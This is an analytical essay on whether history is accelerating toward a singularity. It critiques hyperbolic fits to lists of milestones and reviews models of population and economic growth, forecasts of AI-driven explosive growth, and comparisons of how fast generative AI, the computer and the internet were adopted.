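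Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone added to the world. By complexity he means, roughly, how hard the world is to describe, and nobody can measure that directly. So he assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the gap that follows it. He also assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which gives

complexity added = importance / gap

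If every milestone has an importance of 1, the complexity it adds is 1 divided by the number of years until the next milestone. The industrial revolution, dated 1777, came 123 years before the next milestone, so it added 1/123, or 0.008. Nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA form a single milestone dated 1950, 45 years before the internet, so it added 1/45, or 0.022. By this measure, the 1950 milestone added nearly three times as much complexity as the industrial revolution.

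The formula uses only the dates. Modis's complexity is the inverse of the gap, so saying that complexity has peaked means only that the gaps have stopped shrinking. A milestone's complexity also depends on what happens after it. Modis later noted that AI's early arrival had raised the figure for the internet, although nothing about the internet itself had changed.

He fitted two curves to the results. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. On the logistic curve, the additions rise, peak around 1990 and then fall, so the gaps grow longer again.

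| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Both curves fit the past about equally well, except that the exponential one overshoots the last data point. The choice between 2009 and 2033 therefore depends heavily on the 45-year gap before the internet.

Modis's exponential growth is per milestone rather than per year. If each gap is 2.1 times shorter than the one before, the gaps add up to a finite total, however many there are. On his figures, even an infinite series of milestones would have ended by about 2021.

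In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) observed that the first three dates the exponential curve predicted for milestones had passed without one, and two years later he said the same of all five. He took this as support for the logistic curve. But he was judging his own forecast, and someone else might have counted the smartphone or gene editing as a milestone. An acquaintance once told him that he should have included Facebook.

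Modis (2025) revised his list of milestones in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He treats AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023. That date fits neither of the earlier forecasts, since it is 14 years later than the exponential one and ten years earlier than the logistic one. He also dropped everything before humans tamed fire, which left 14 milestones made from 128 events. With the new list, he expects the next milestone in about 2050–2052 and the one after that in 2085–2092.

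ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 events, as many as Boyer did, and Modis checked and edited them. But a language model learns from what people have already written and tends to emphasize the same things, so its 25 events add little independent evidence about which events mattered.

From the Renaissance onwards, the gaps in the new list are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Modis concludes that complexity is at its peak, but that peak comes from the curve he fitted. The gaps between his dates are still shrinking, and he forecasts a gap of 27 to 29 years after AI, about the same as the last one.

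### A curve that reaches infinity in 2029

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev found a simpler description of the same history. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate by dividing 1 by its length in years. For the 27 milestones that Kurzweil had taken from Modis, which leave out the Big Bang, the best fit is

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

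where t is the year. Two thousand years before 2029, the formula gives about one milestone in a thousand years. Two hundred years before, it gives about one a century. R-squared, the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.999.

This is hyperbolic growth. The rate doubles whenever the time left until 2029 halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the rate becomes infinite in 2029. Kurzweil described his trend as exponential, but as Korotayev points out, an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite and would only look infinite to people living through them.

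Korotayev got almost the same result from a second list. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had picked out 20 turning points, starting with the origin of life. The best fit to Panov's dates is 1.886 / (2027 − t), again with an R-squared of 0.999. Panov himself had calculated that each gap was on average 2.67 times shorter than the last, and that the gaps would shrink to zero in 2004.

Neither Panov nor Korotayev expects the rate of change to become infinite. World population once grew along a curve of the same form as Korotayev's, but it left that curve in the early 1970s, decades before the curve would have reached infinity. Korotayev thinks the milestones are also leaving their curve and that their pace has already begun to slow. He links the two because population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between Panov's milestones, close to the factor by which the gaps shrank. If more people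 produce more inventions, slower population growth should eventually slow the milestones too. Panov later studied how scientific and technological growth slows down.

David LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes the slowdown mathematically, with growth that starts out faster than exponential and then levels off as it approaches a limit. LePoire points out that Modis's data could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity. The two curves look much alike until the turning point, so we can't tell from the milestones up to 1995 which one they follow.

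Events since 1995 count against a literal reading of Korotayev's formula. From 1995, the formula predicts a gap of about 17 years, so the next milestone should have come in 2012 and three more by late 2026. Modis counts only one. This shortfall fits the slowdown Korotayev expects, but people may also need more time to decide which recent events count as milestones.

The date of 2029 is much less certain than the close fit suggests. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted the same kind of curve to both lists and got 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 years, which had already passed, for Panov's. They warn that the date depends strongly on where the data end.

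Part of Bellina and colleagues' disagreement with Korotayev seems to come from a dating error. Modis counted his dates back from 2000, but they count the same dates back from 2020, which moves the whole list 20 years later. Correcting this changes their date from 2058 to 2038.

They also ran a version of their model that never becomes infinite because it moves forward one milestone at a time, as history does. It gives a gap of about 30 years after the internet, which would put the next milestone in 2025 on Modis's dates. That is close to his date for AI, but other curves fitted to nearly the same data gave 2009, 2012 and 2033, so at least one was likely to come close.

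### How choosing events can produce the same curve

The hyperbolic curve could also come from the way people choose events. We know the recent past in more detail than the distant past, and we care more about it. Suppose someone making a list therefore tends to choose each event at about half the age of the one before, counting ages back from the year they make the list. If one milestone has age a, the next has age a/2. The gap between them is also a/2, so the rate is 1 divided by a/2, or 2/a.

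The next step depends on where we plot that rate. Korotayev plots it at the start of the gap, where the age is a. The curve is then

rate = 2 / (year of the list − t)

This is Korotayev's formula with 2 in place of 2.054 and the year of the list in place of 2029. Plotting each rate at the middle of its gap would change the 2 to 1.5, and plotting it at the end would change it to 1. Korotayev mentions in a footnote that using the midpoint would bring his constant closer to 1 than to 2. The size of the constant therefore depends partly on where in the gap each rate is plotted.

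The lists follow the halving rule quite closely. In the list Korotayev used for his first fit, the median milestone is 49% as old as the one before it. If each milestone is k times as old as the one before, the constant is 1 / (1 − k), so his two constants, 2.054 and 1.886, correspond to k values of 0.51 and 0.47.

The rule produces the curve even when nothing has accelerated. A monastery's chronicle might record exactly one notable event a year for a thousand years. If a monk writing a short history chose the events from 1,000, 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 16, 8, 4 and 2 years ago, the gaps between them would shrink from 500 years to two. Anyone who fitted Korotayev's curve to those events would conclude that their rate was about to become infinite, although it had always been one a year.

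The R-squared of 0.999 doesn't help rule this out. Leaving aside the internet, each milestone in the list that Kurzweil used is between a quarter and two-thirds as old as the one before, so the choices were far from regular. A typical rate is about 20% off the curve, but this hardly shows on a logarithmic scale because the rates vary by a factor of more than 100 million. Placing each event at random between a quarter and three-quarters of the age of the one before would usually give an R-squared above 0.99.

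Modis's procedure makes shrinking gaps more likely. To fit 700,000 years on one chart, he sorted the 128 events of his 2025 list into bins that grow wider by a constant factor further back in time, then treated each cluster as one milestone. The gaps between milestones therefore tend to widen in proportion to age, as the bins do. Two events 44 years apart in the twentieth century can become separate milestones, while two Stone Age events thousands of years apart are likely to merge.

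LePoire's list shows how easy it is to find something to match a chosen set of dates, since history seems to contain enough important events to fit almost any regular spacing. His 18 dates are 15 billion years ago, 5 billion, 1.5 billion and so on down to 50, each about a third as old as the one before. He puts speech at 1.5 million years ago, fire at 500,000, agriculture at 15,000 and a "commercial revolution" at 1,500.

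If the curve comes from the choice of events, the date at which it becomes infinite should usually fall close to the time when someone made the list, whereas a real trend towards a fixed date should give the same answer in any century. The American historian Henry Adams calculated such a date in 1909 and got 1921. Panov's work in the early 2000s gave 2004, and Modis's exponential curve from 2002 ends in about 2021. These dates shift with the time of the calculation, as we would expect if the curve came from the choice of events. However, a second version of Adams's calculation gave 2025, which doesn't fit this pattern and is close to Korotayev's dates.

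### Modis's reply, and the agreement between lists

Modis raised the objection himself in a chapter for a 2012 book, and he says the editor strongly opposed including it. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought Facebook as important as the internet, and whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He wrote that fading memories alone could explain why the milestones get closer together towards the present.

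In 2025 he gave three reasons for thinking that the problem is limited. First, the few most important events should stay important however old they become. Second, his forecasts depend mainly on the six latest milestones in the fit, from the Renaissance onwards, and people are unlikely to have forgotten a major event from so short a period. Third, people recognised the importance of most of the recent milestones at once, so he is unlikely to have missed any.

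The first reason is valid but limited. People won't forget agriculture, but they can remember an event and still see it in less detail. "Domestication of fire" may cover dozens of separate discoveries over tens of thousands of years, while the twentieth century has separate entries for 1900, 1950 and 1995. An archaeologist with perfect records might divide the age of fire just as finely.

The second reason counts against the method as much as for it, because if the result depends on six milestones, the long history behind them adds very little evidence. The third reason is doubtful. When Bell Laboratories announced the transistor in 1948, *The New York Times* gave it a few paragraphs at the end of a column of radio news.

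Korotayev defends the curve differently, by arguing that Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva arrived at it independently. He admits he seriously doubted many of the events and dates in both lists, and began to take the lists seriously only when he found that almost the same equation described both. Neither man knew of the other's list, and they had no sources in common. Modis used Western works, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and nine more were Russian translations.

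The lists also differ a good deal. Only the origin of life appears in both with much the same name and date. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them match.

Korotayev finds the agreement between the curves more impressive because the lists are so different. But we would also expect this agreement if the curve came from how the list-makers chose events. Two people who each pick a next event half as old as the last will get the same curve even if they choose different events. If they were both detecting the same real revolutions, their lists should have had more events in common. Using separate sources doesn't remove this bias, because historians writing in Russian and in English all lived in the twentieth century and knew it in more detail than the Stone Age.

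The agreement on the constants is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people with quite different spacings would still get similar equations. The constant is 2 if the age falls by a factor of 2 at each step, and 1.5 if it falls by a factor of 3. Any factor above 2 gives a constant between 1 and 2.

Modis's two lists provide another test, because he changed the dates of some events between them. He moved spoken language from the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, in the earlier list to *Homo sapiens*, less than 300,000 years ago, in the 2025 list. He moved fire the other way, from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago. Modis reports that the curve has kept much the same shape, which he finds encouraging. But if the shape stays much the same when the date for language moves by nearly two million years, it is weak evidence of when language arrived or how quickly writing followed.

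Lists of milestones can't establish that history has accelerated, because a steady history and an accelerating one would both produce them. History may still have accelerated, and there are good reasons to expect some acceleration. One comes from Bellina and colleagues' model, in which people invent new things by combining old ones. With M things to combine, there are about 2^M possible combinations. If larger combinations are less likely to work, the rate of invention is proportional to (1 + α)^M, where α measures how often combinations succeed. Each new invention then multiplies the rate by 1 + α, and the gaps between inventions shrink by the same factor.

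Fitting the model to the milestone lists gives factors of about 1.7 for Modis and 1.8 for Panov. Any bias in the lists also affects these estimates, but the mechanism is plausible and gives a more precise version of Kurzweil's feedback. It would produce a hyperbolic curve even in an unbiased list of real events.

A fairer test would use events that somebody counted as they happened, under a single rule. Patents come close, because the US patent office has recorded them since long before anyone argued about a singularity. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of American patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, not hyperbolically. Exponential growth is still a form of acceleration, because the gap between one patent and the next keeps shrinking, but it is milder than hyperbolic growth. Its doubling time is constant, and there is no date at which the rate becomes infinite. Patent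 counts are imperfect, since patent law has changed and a trivial patent counts as much as an important one, but they don't depend on how well people remember each invention today.

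## Testing for acceleration in population and output

Population and economic output are better tests than milestones because they don't depend on which events someone chose to list. A head count means the same thing in any century, and historians who disagree about a total can at least argue from the same censuses. Both measures also reflect technology. As the economist Robin Hanson (1998) notes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, for most of history better tools and crops mainly produced more people, who still lived near subsistence. In the last century or two wealth has grown faster than population, so output has become the better measure.

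The figures before about 1800 are weak. Most economists use those of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who worked region by region, using sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the period after 200 BCE and archaeology for earlier periods. They conceded, half-jokingly, that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Estimates for prehistory are even weaker. One widely used series puts the population a million years ago at 125,000, while Hanson prefers genetic estimates of about half a million.

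Early output figures add very little evidence beyond the population figures. Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per head, in the version DeLong (1998) used, begin only in 1820. For earlier periods, economists multiply population by an income close to subsistence. For example, 4 million people at $400 each gives a world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 prices. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) observes that population growth alone would have put output on the same kind of accelerating curve, even if the surplus above subsistence had never grown.

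### Von Foerster's doomsday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, so the predicted population becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his co-authors gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, although Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe it.

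This is the same kind of hyperbolic curve that Korotayev fitted to milestones. Exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, has the solution N = N₀ exp(at), where N₀ is the starting population, and this is finite at every date. In von Foerster's case the growth rate is roughly proportional to N, so that dN/dt = aN². Dividing both sides by N² and integrating gives 1/N = 1/N₀ − at, or

N = N₀ / (1 − aN₀t)

This becomes infinite at t = 1/(aN₀), where aN₀ is the initial growth rate. The table compares two populations that both start out growing at 2% a year.

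| Years later | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 times as large | 2 times as large |
| 40 | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 49 | 2.7 times | 50 times |
| 50 | 2.7 times | infinite |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k). Von Foerster's best fit had k at about 1, which makes the power about 2, but N reaches infinity at a finite date for any k above zero. A small k can put that date far away. If k is 0.1 and the starting growth rate is 2%, N reaches infinity after 500 years.

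Exponential growth therefore requires k to be exactly zero, which economists usually assume. Sandberg remarks in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that published growth models mostly seem to avoid explosive growth by choosing equations that rule it out. Population can't become infinite, so some such restriction must eventually apply, but a model that breaks down near its singularity can still describe the growth leading up to it.

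### Kremer's loop from people to ideas

Von Foerster's team were engineers and offered little economic explanation for their curve. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His simplest model has four steps:

1. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The power α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last.
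2. When income per head rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children until it falls back. Better technology therefore ends up supporting a larger population at the same income.
3. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is therefore g × p, where g is the research productivity of one person.
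4. Combining these, the growth rate of population is gp/(1 − α).

In the last line, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the equation with N² again. A world with twice as many people has twice as many inventors, and each invention is as useful to a billion people as to a million.

Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using 37 periods from a million years ago to 1990. On average, the growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. Starting from the 1960 population of three billion, that slope implies an infinite population in about 2023, which is close to von Foerster's date although Kremer's data go back much further. He also argued that random errors in the data should hide the pattern rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population in one year, the growth that follows looks too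 fast. This makes small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of the pattern he found.

Kremer's other test compares regions that had no contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from Europe, Asia and Africa. In his model, regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have progressed faster. By 1500 the connected Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The ranking fits the model, but it covers only five cases, and larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain it.

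### Hanson's separate growth modes

Hanson read the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth with jumps between them. He fitted 54 estimates of world output from two million BCE onwards with three such periods: foraging (which he calls hunting), farming and industry.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Came to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
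| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But we would expect Hanson's model to fit better, because it has eight parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry implies growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson explains this by saying that the shift from farming to industry is very gradual and would be only halfway through in 2020. If so, growth should have been speeding up in the years before 2020, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than the roughly 15 years Hanson gave for his own day.

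To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. He took two speedup ratios from economic history and a third from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before foraging began. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, a range he called "remarkably precise".

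The precision disappears in another version of his model. A plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, but its speed-ups vary much more, giving possible doubling times from about three weeks to four years. If the next speed-up were drawn at random from the same bell curve as the earlier ones (on a logarithmic scale), the 95% range for the new doubling time would be about three hours to nearly 500 years. Hanson's own summary also changed. His June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, said one month to four years, while the abstract of the December 2000 version says the evidence "weakly suggests" days.

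The date of the next growth mode is no more certain. If industry produces as much growth as farming or foraging did before the next mode begins, that mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it instead matches the long growth of animal brains, the date is 2072. Hanson also tested his models using only data up to 1900. The four-exponential version predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the shift to industry forty years too late.

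### Roodman's model with chance built in

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman tried to include the ups and downs of history in a model of world output, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. As in Kremer's model, growth can rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks also hit the economy constantly, and their effects carry forward. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy in one century leaves a smaller base for growth in the next.

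He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories. In a smaller batch that he plotted, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE in one history and has not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range reflects imprecision in the fitted numbers, not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Adding chance to the model made almost no difference to whether an explosion happens.

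For each date, Roodman refitted the model to earlier data only and checked where actual output fell among the simulated values. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, the results should have been scattered evenly, with no runs of high or low values. The evidence of a break in the nineteenth century is not overwhelming, though, since Roodman puts the chance of a surge that surprising at about one in ten.

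The gap between Roodman's curve and actual growth has widened since then. On the smooth version of the curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, the world economy should be growing by about 8.5% a year in 2026, but it is growing by about 3%. Roodman posted the technical paper again in May 2026 with the same median date of 2047. In the abstract, he contrasts that date with a conventional forecast of growth settling at 2.5% a year or less, and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

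### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tested what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the start of farming until the twentieth century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He found the case for it weak, mainly because the early data are poor.

Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before 1500 depends on the estimate used for the year 1. In the figures Kremer used, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1, or 0.037% a year, and then to 425 million in 1500, or 0.061% a year. Maddison put the population in the year 1 at 231 million. With that estimate, growth is 0.041% a year in both periods, so there is no acceleration. Some of it returns if the later period runs to 1600, when the rate becomes 0.054%, but a forecast about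 the twenty-first century shouldn't depend on a choice like that. Radiocarbon dates, another rough guide to population, often show isolated bursts of fast growth before the year 1, where a smooth curve would have slow growth throughout.

Kremer puts population growth before farming at less than 0.00073% a year. No plausible error would raise that to the rate of the farming era, or raise the farming era's rate to the 2% of the 1960s. But we can't tell from the data whether growth accelerated steadily within the farming era or jumped when farming began and again with industry.

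If growth accelerated steadily for 12,000 years, the long trend is a reason to forecast more acceleration. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, with its own causes such as coal, science or new institutions, then history since the start of farming contains only one great speed-up, and we can infer very little from it about when to expect another. Roodman's run of high values from 1820 to 1913 favours the one-off reading. But Kremer found that population already helped predict growth in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industry affected either. Incomes in parts of north-western Europe had also been rising for centuries before factories appeared.

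In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman largely accepted the complaint about the data. He called the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might add nothing to a verbal debate. But he warned against just drawing a different curve through the points, because any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, will fit if someone attributes every departure from it to unexplained error. This is a reason not to read too much into Hanson's close fit or von Foerster's.

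### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Von Foerster's formula predicts about 27 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was 7.8 billion. Population took a long time to fall behind the formula because it had first got ahead. In 1968 the formula predicted growth of only 1.7%, and Willms points out that in 1994 there were still more people than it predicted. By then the formula predicted growth of 3% a year, about twice the actual rate.

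Growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children as incomes rose and more children survived, not because people ran out of food or space. Step 2 of Kremer's model therefore no longer held. Kremer expected this, and a fuller version of his model allows for it. In *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) calls the change the cancellation of the singularity, because richer societies no longer turned extra wealth into more people, and therefore more inventors.

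World output also slowed relative to its earlier accelerating trend at about the same time. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the departure to around 1950 and finds that output has since grown almost exponentially. Growth in the richest countries had already mostly stopped accelerating. American income per head has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, apart from swings such as the Depression. World output growth has held up better than population growth partly because China and other poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones, and that boost will end once they have caught up.

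Even that steady growth has needed more and more researchers. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divide productivity growth by the amount of research behind it. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effective research effort in the United States rose 23-fold, while growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend in computing speed that Kurzweil used as his best evidence was therefore steady only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

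Growth can accelerate even when ideas are getting harder to find, so Bloom and colleagues' results don't prove that growth cannot explode, though they are often cited as proof. In Kremer's general model, technology grows at the rate gp × A^(φ−1), where p is population, A is the level of technology, g is research productivity per person, and φ sets how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. At φ = 1, ideas are no harder to find than before, and the lower φ is, the harder they get. In a farming economy where land's share of income is a third, population growth still accelerates unless φ is −2 or lower. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole American economy implies a φ of roughly −2, which is at the limit. But if people also build up machines and buildings, so that land's share is only a tenth, the limit drops to about −9. The growing difficulty of finding ideas slows the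 feedback between population and technology, but it was falling birth rates that ended it.

### What could restart it

If machines could do research, extra wealth could again pay for extra researchers, because companies can build computers much faster than families can raise children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly argues that an economy doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines can replace human labour.

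Roodman's small example shows how growth could become explosive. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. The example assumes that labour grows with investment, which stopped being true of people in the 1960s but would be true of machines.

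Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the modern version of the argument in a 2021 report. He defined explosive growth as 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate, and argued that it was a serious possibility this century if AI could replace nearly all human workers. In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive but concluded that nobody should be highly confident either way.

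*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Once the two totals are similar, overall research effort should grow far faster than it ever has, enough by the paper's estimate for a century of technological progress in under ten years. This step is the weakest, because research also needs experiments, factories and clinical trials, which more thinking does not automatically speed up.

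*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the condition for acceleration in research on AI itself. Let r be the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when researchers double the total work they have ever done. If machines do all the research and C is that total, then, in suitable units,

dC/dt = C^r

This is von Foerster's equation again, with r in place of 1 + k. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and all the doublings together take less than eight years. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, even though no human is involved.

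Estimates of the return vary widely. Bloom and colleagues' results imply a return of about a third for the American economy as a whole and about 5 for computer chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that the return for AI software is more likely than not above one. How much AI already contributes to AI research is a separate question, and answering it requires measurements of current systems.

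*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also distinguishes making AI more efficient from making it more capable. Reducing the computing power AI needs to run acts like population growth, because the same computers can then run more automated researchers. Greater capability raises the limit on what those researchers can achieve but does not increase their number. If a laboratory's systems became ever more capable but needed ever more computing power to run, its acceleration would therefore fade.

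The main objection is that the slowest tasks limit how fast research can go. Suppose a project has ten equally long tasks that must be done in turn. If machines finish nine of them instantly, the project still takes a tenth of the original time, and research can't keep speeding up indefinitely unless the tenth task is automated too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several economic models with this feature. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2017 that hard-to-improve sectors can hold back growth even when machines generate the ideas. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a similar result in 2026 for an economy in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas.

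Davidson and colleagues replied in 2026 with a model in which progress in one field helps others. In this model, growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. So both sides accept that unautomated tasks slow research, but they disagree about how quickly machines will take them on.

Published growth forecasts differ widely, and the data can't settle the disagreement. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares three. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model gives 18% a year once machines can do every task, which they assume takes 20 years. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.12% a year over a decade. He assumes that AI will profitably take over only a small share of tasks in that time,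 so most of the difference between his forecast and the others comes from how much work they expect machines to do.

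## Measuring how fast AI is spreading and what it has changed

On a like-for-like comparison, AI has probably spread among workers faster than the computer or the internet did. In the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) for their jobs, but it assisted only about 6% of all working hours. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on machines soon doing most of the world's work. AI has had no clear effect on national output yet, and the best evidence of an effect on jobs is limited to young workers in certain occupations.

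### AI against the computer and the internet

The most useful American figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), they describe their August 2024 survey as the first nationally representative one in the United States to cover generative AI both at work and outside it. They have repeated it every quarter since, asking employed people aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who said yes was 33% in the third quarter of 2024, 31% in the next quarter and 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank's data site.

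Bick, Blandin and Deming count AI's years from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Within two years, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI at work or at home, whereas only 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM's went on sale in 1981. According to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which relies on the same research, the internet took about five years to reach the level that AI reached in two. Anthropic develops AI and has an interest in describing its spread as unprecedented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by independent scientists, also finds that AI has spread faster than the computer and the internet.

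Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, start counting nearly four years earlier, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. By this measure, AI took seven years to reach 45% of employed adults. The internet had reached about the same share after seven years, and the computer took sixteen. Esposito and Zhang are both affiliated with micro1, an AI company that recruits people to help train AI systems, so the company also has an interest in how people see AI's effect on work.

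The table gives each technology an early and a late starting date, and counts the years until it reached 42% to 46% of workers.

| Technology | Share of workers | Years from the early start | Years from the late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 (Apple II and rivals, 1977) | 12 (IBM PC, 1981) |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 10 (World Wide Web, 1991) | 6 (commercial opening, 1995) |
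| Generative AI | 43% in early 2026 | 7 (GPT-2, 2019) | 3 (ChatGPT, 2022) |

AI spread the fastest of the three in either column. Esposito and Zhang find that it spread about as fast as the internet because they use AI's early date and the internet's late one. With AI's late date and the internet's early one, they would have found that AI spread three times as fast.

GPT-2 is a poor choice for the first usable product. It continued whatever text the user gave it, often badly, and OpenAI held back the full version for most of 2019. Hardly anyone could have used it for office work, whereas the computers of 1977 were on sale in shops. ChatGPT is slightly late, since GitHub was already selling an AI coding assistant by mid-2022 and other companies were selling writing tools. Counting from 2021 or 2022 would give AI four or five years, a little less than the internet's six.

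AI's lead over the computer is much more certain than its lead over the internet, which is small enough that differences between the surveys could explain it. Bick, Blandin and Deming survey people online, and people who are rarely online probably use AI less. The internet figure also rose from 26% of workers in 2000 to 42% in 2001, a jump so large that a change in the survey may explain part of it.

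Cost explains much of AI's lead over the personal computer. A personal computer in the 1980s cost a large part of a month's wages or more, while anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that 82.5% of students at Middlebury College in Vermont were using AI for their studies about two years after ChatGPT's release, up from less than 10% before the spring of 2023. They attribute the speed partly to students already having the devices they needed and paying nothing for the software. Like the social networks in the "50 million users" charts, AI is spreading through equipment that took decades to install.

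### Development times

Esposito and Zhang also compare how long each technology took to get from a breakthrough to a usable product.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Development time | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and the Pearl Street power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | 14 years | None given |
| Computer | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80, 1977 | 6 years | IBM PC, 1981 |
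| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | 6 years | ChatGPT, 2022 |

AlexNet was an image-recognition program that won a 2012 contest by a wide margin and led many researchers to work on neural networks. "Mass standard" is Esposito and Zhang's term for the product that most people came to know.

Development times don't show that AI came faster than earlier technologies. The apparent fall from 14 years to six depends on treating Niagara as electricity's first usable product. The Pearl Street station was selling electric light in New York in 1882, three years after Edison's lamp. If we count that as the first product, electricity had the shortest development time of the three. AI's figure could also be ten years, from AlexNet to ChatGPT, or five, from the 2017 invention of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

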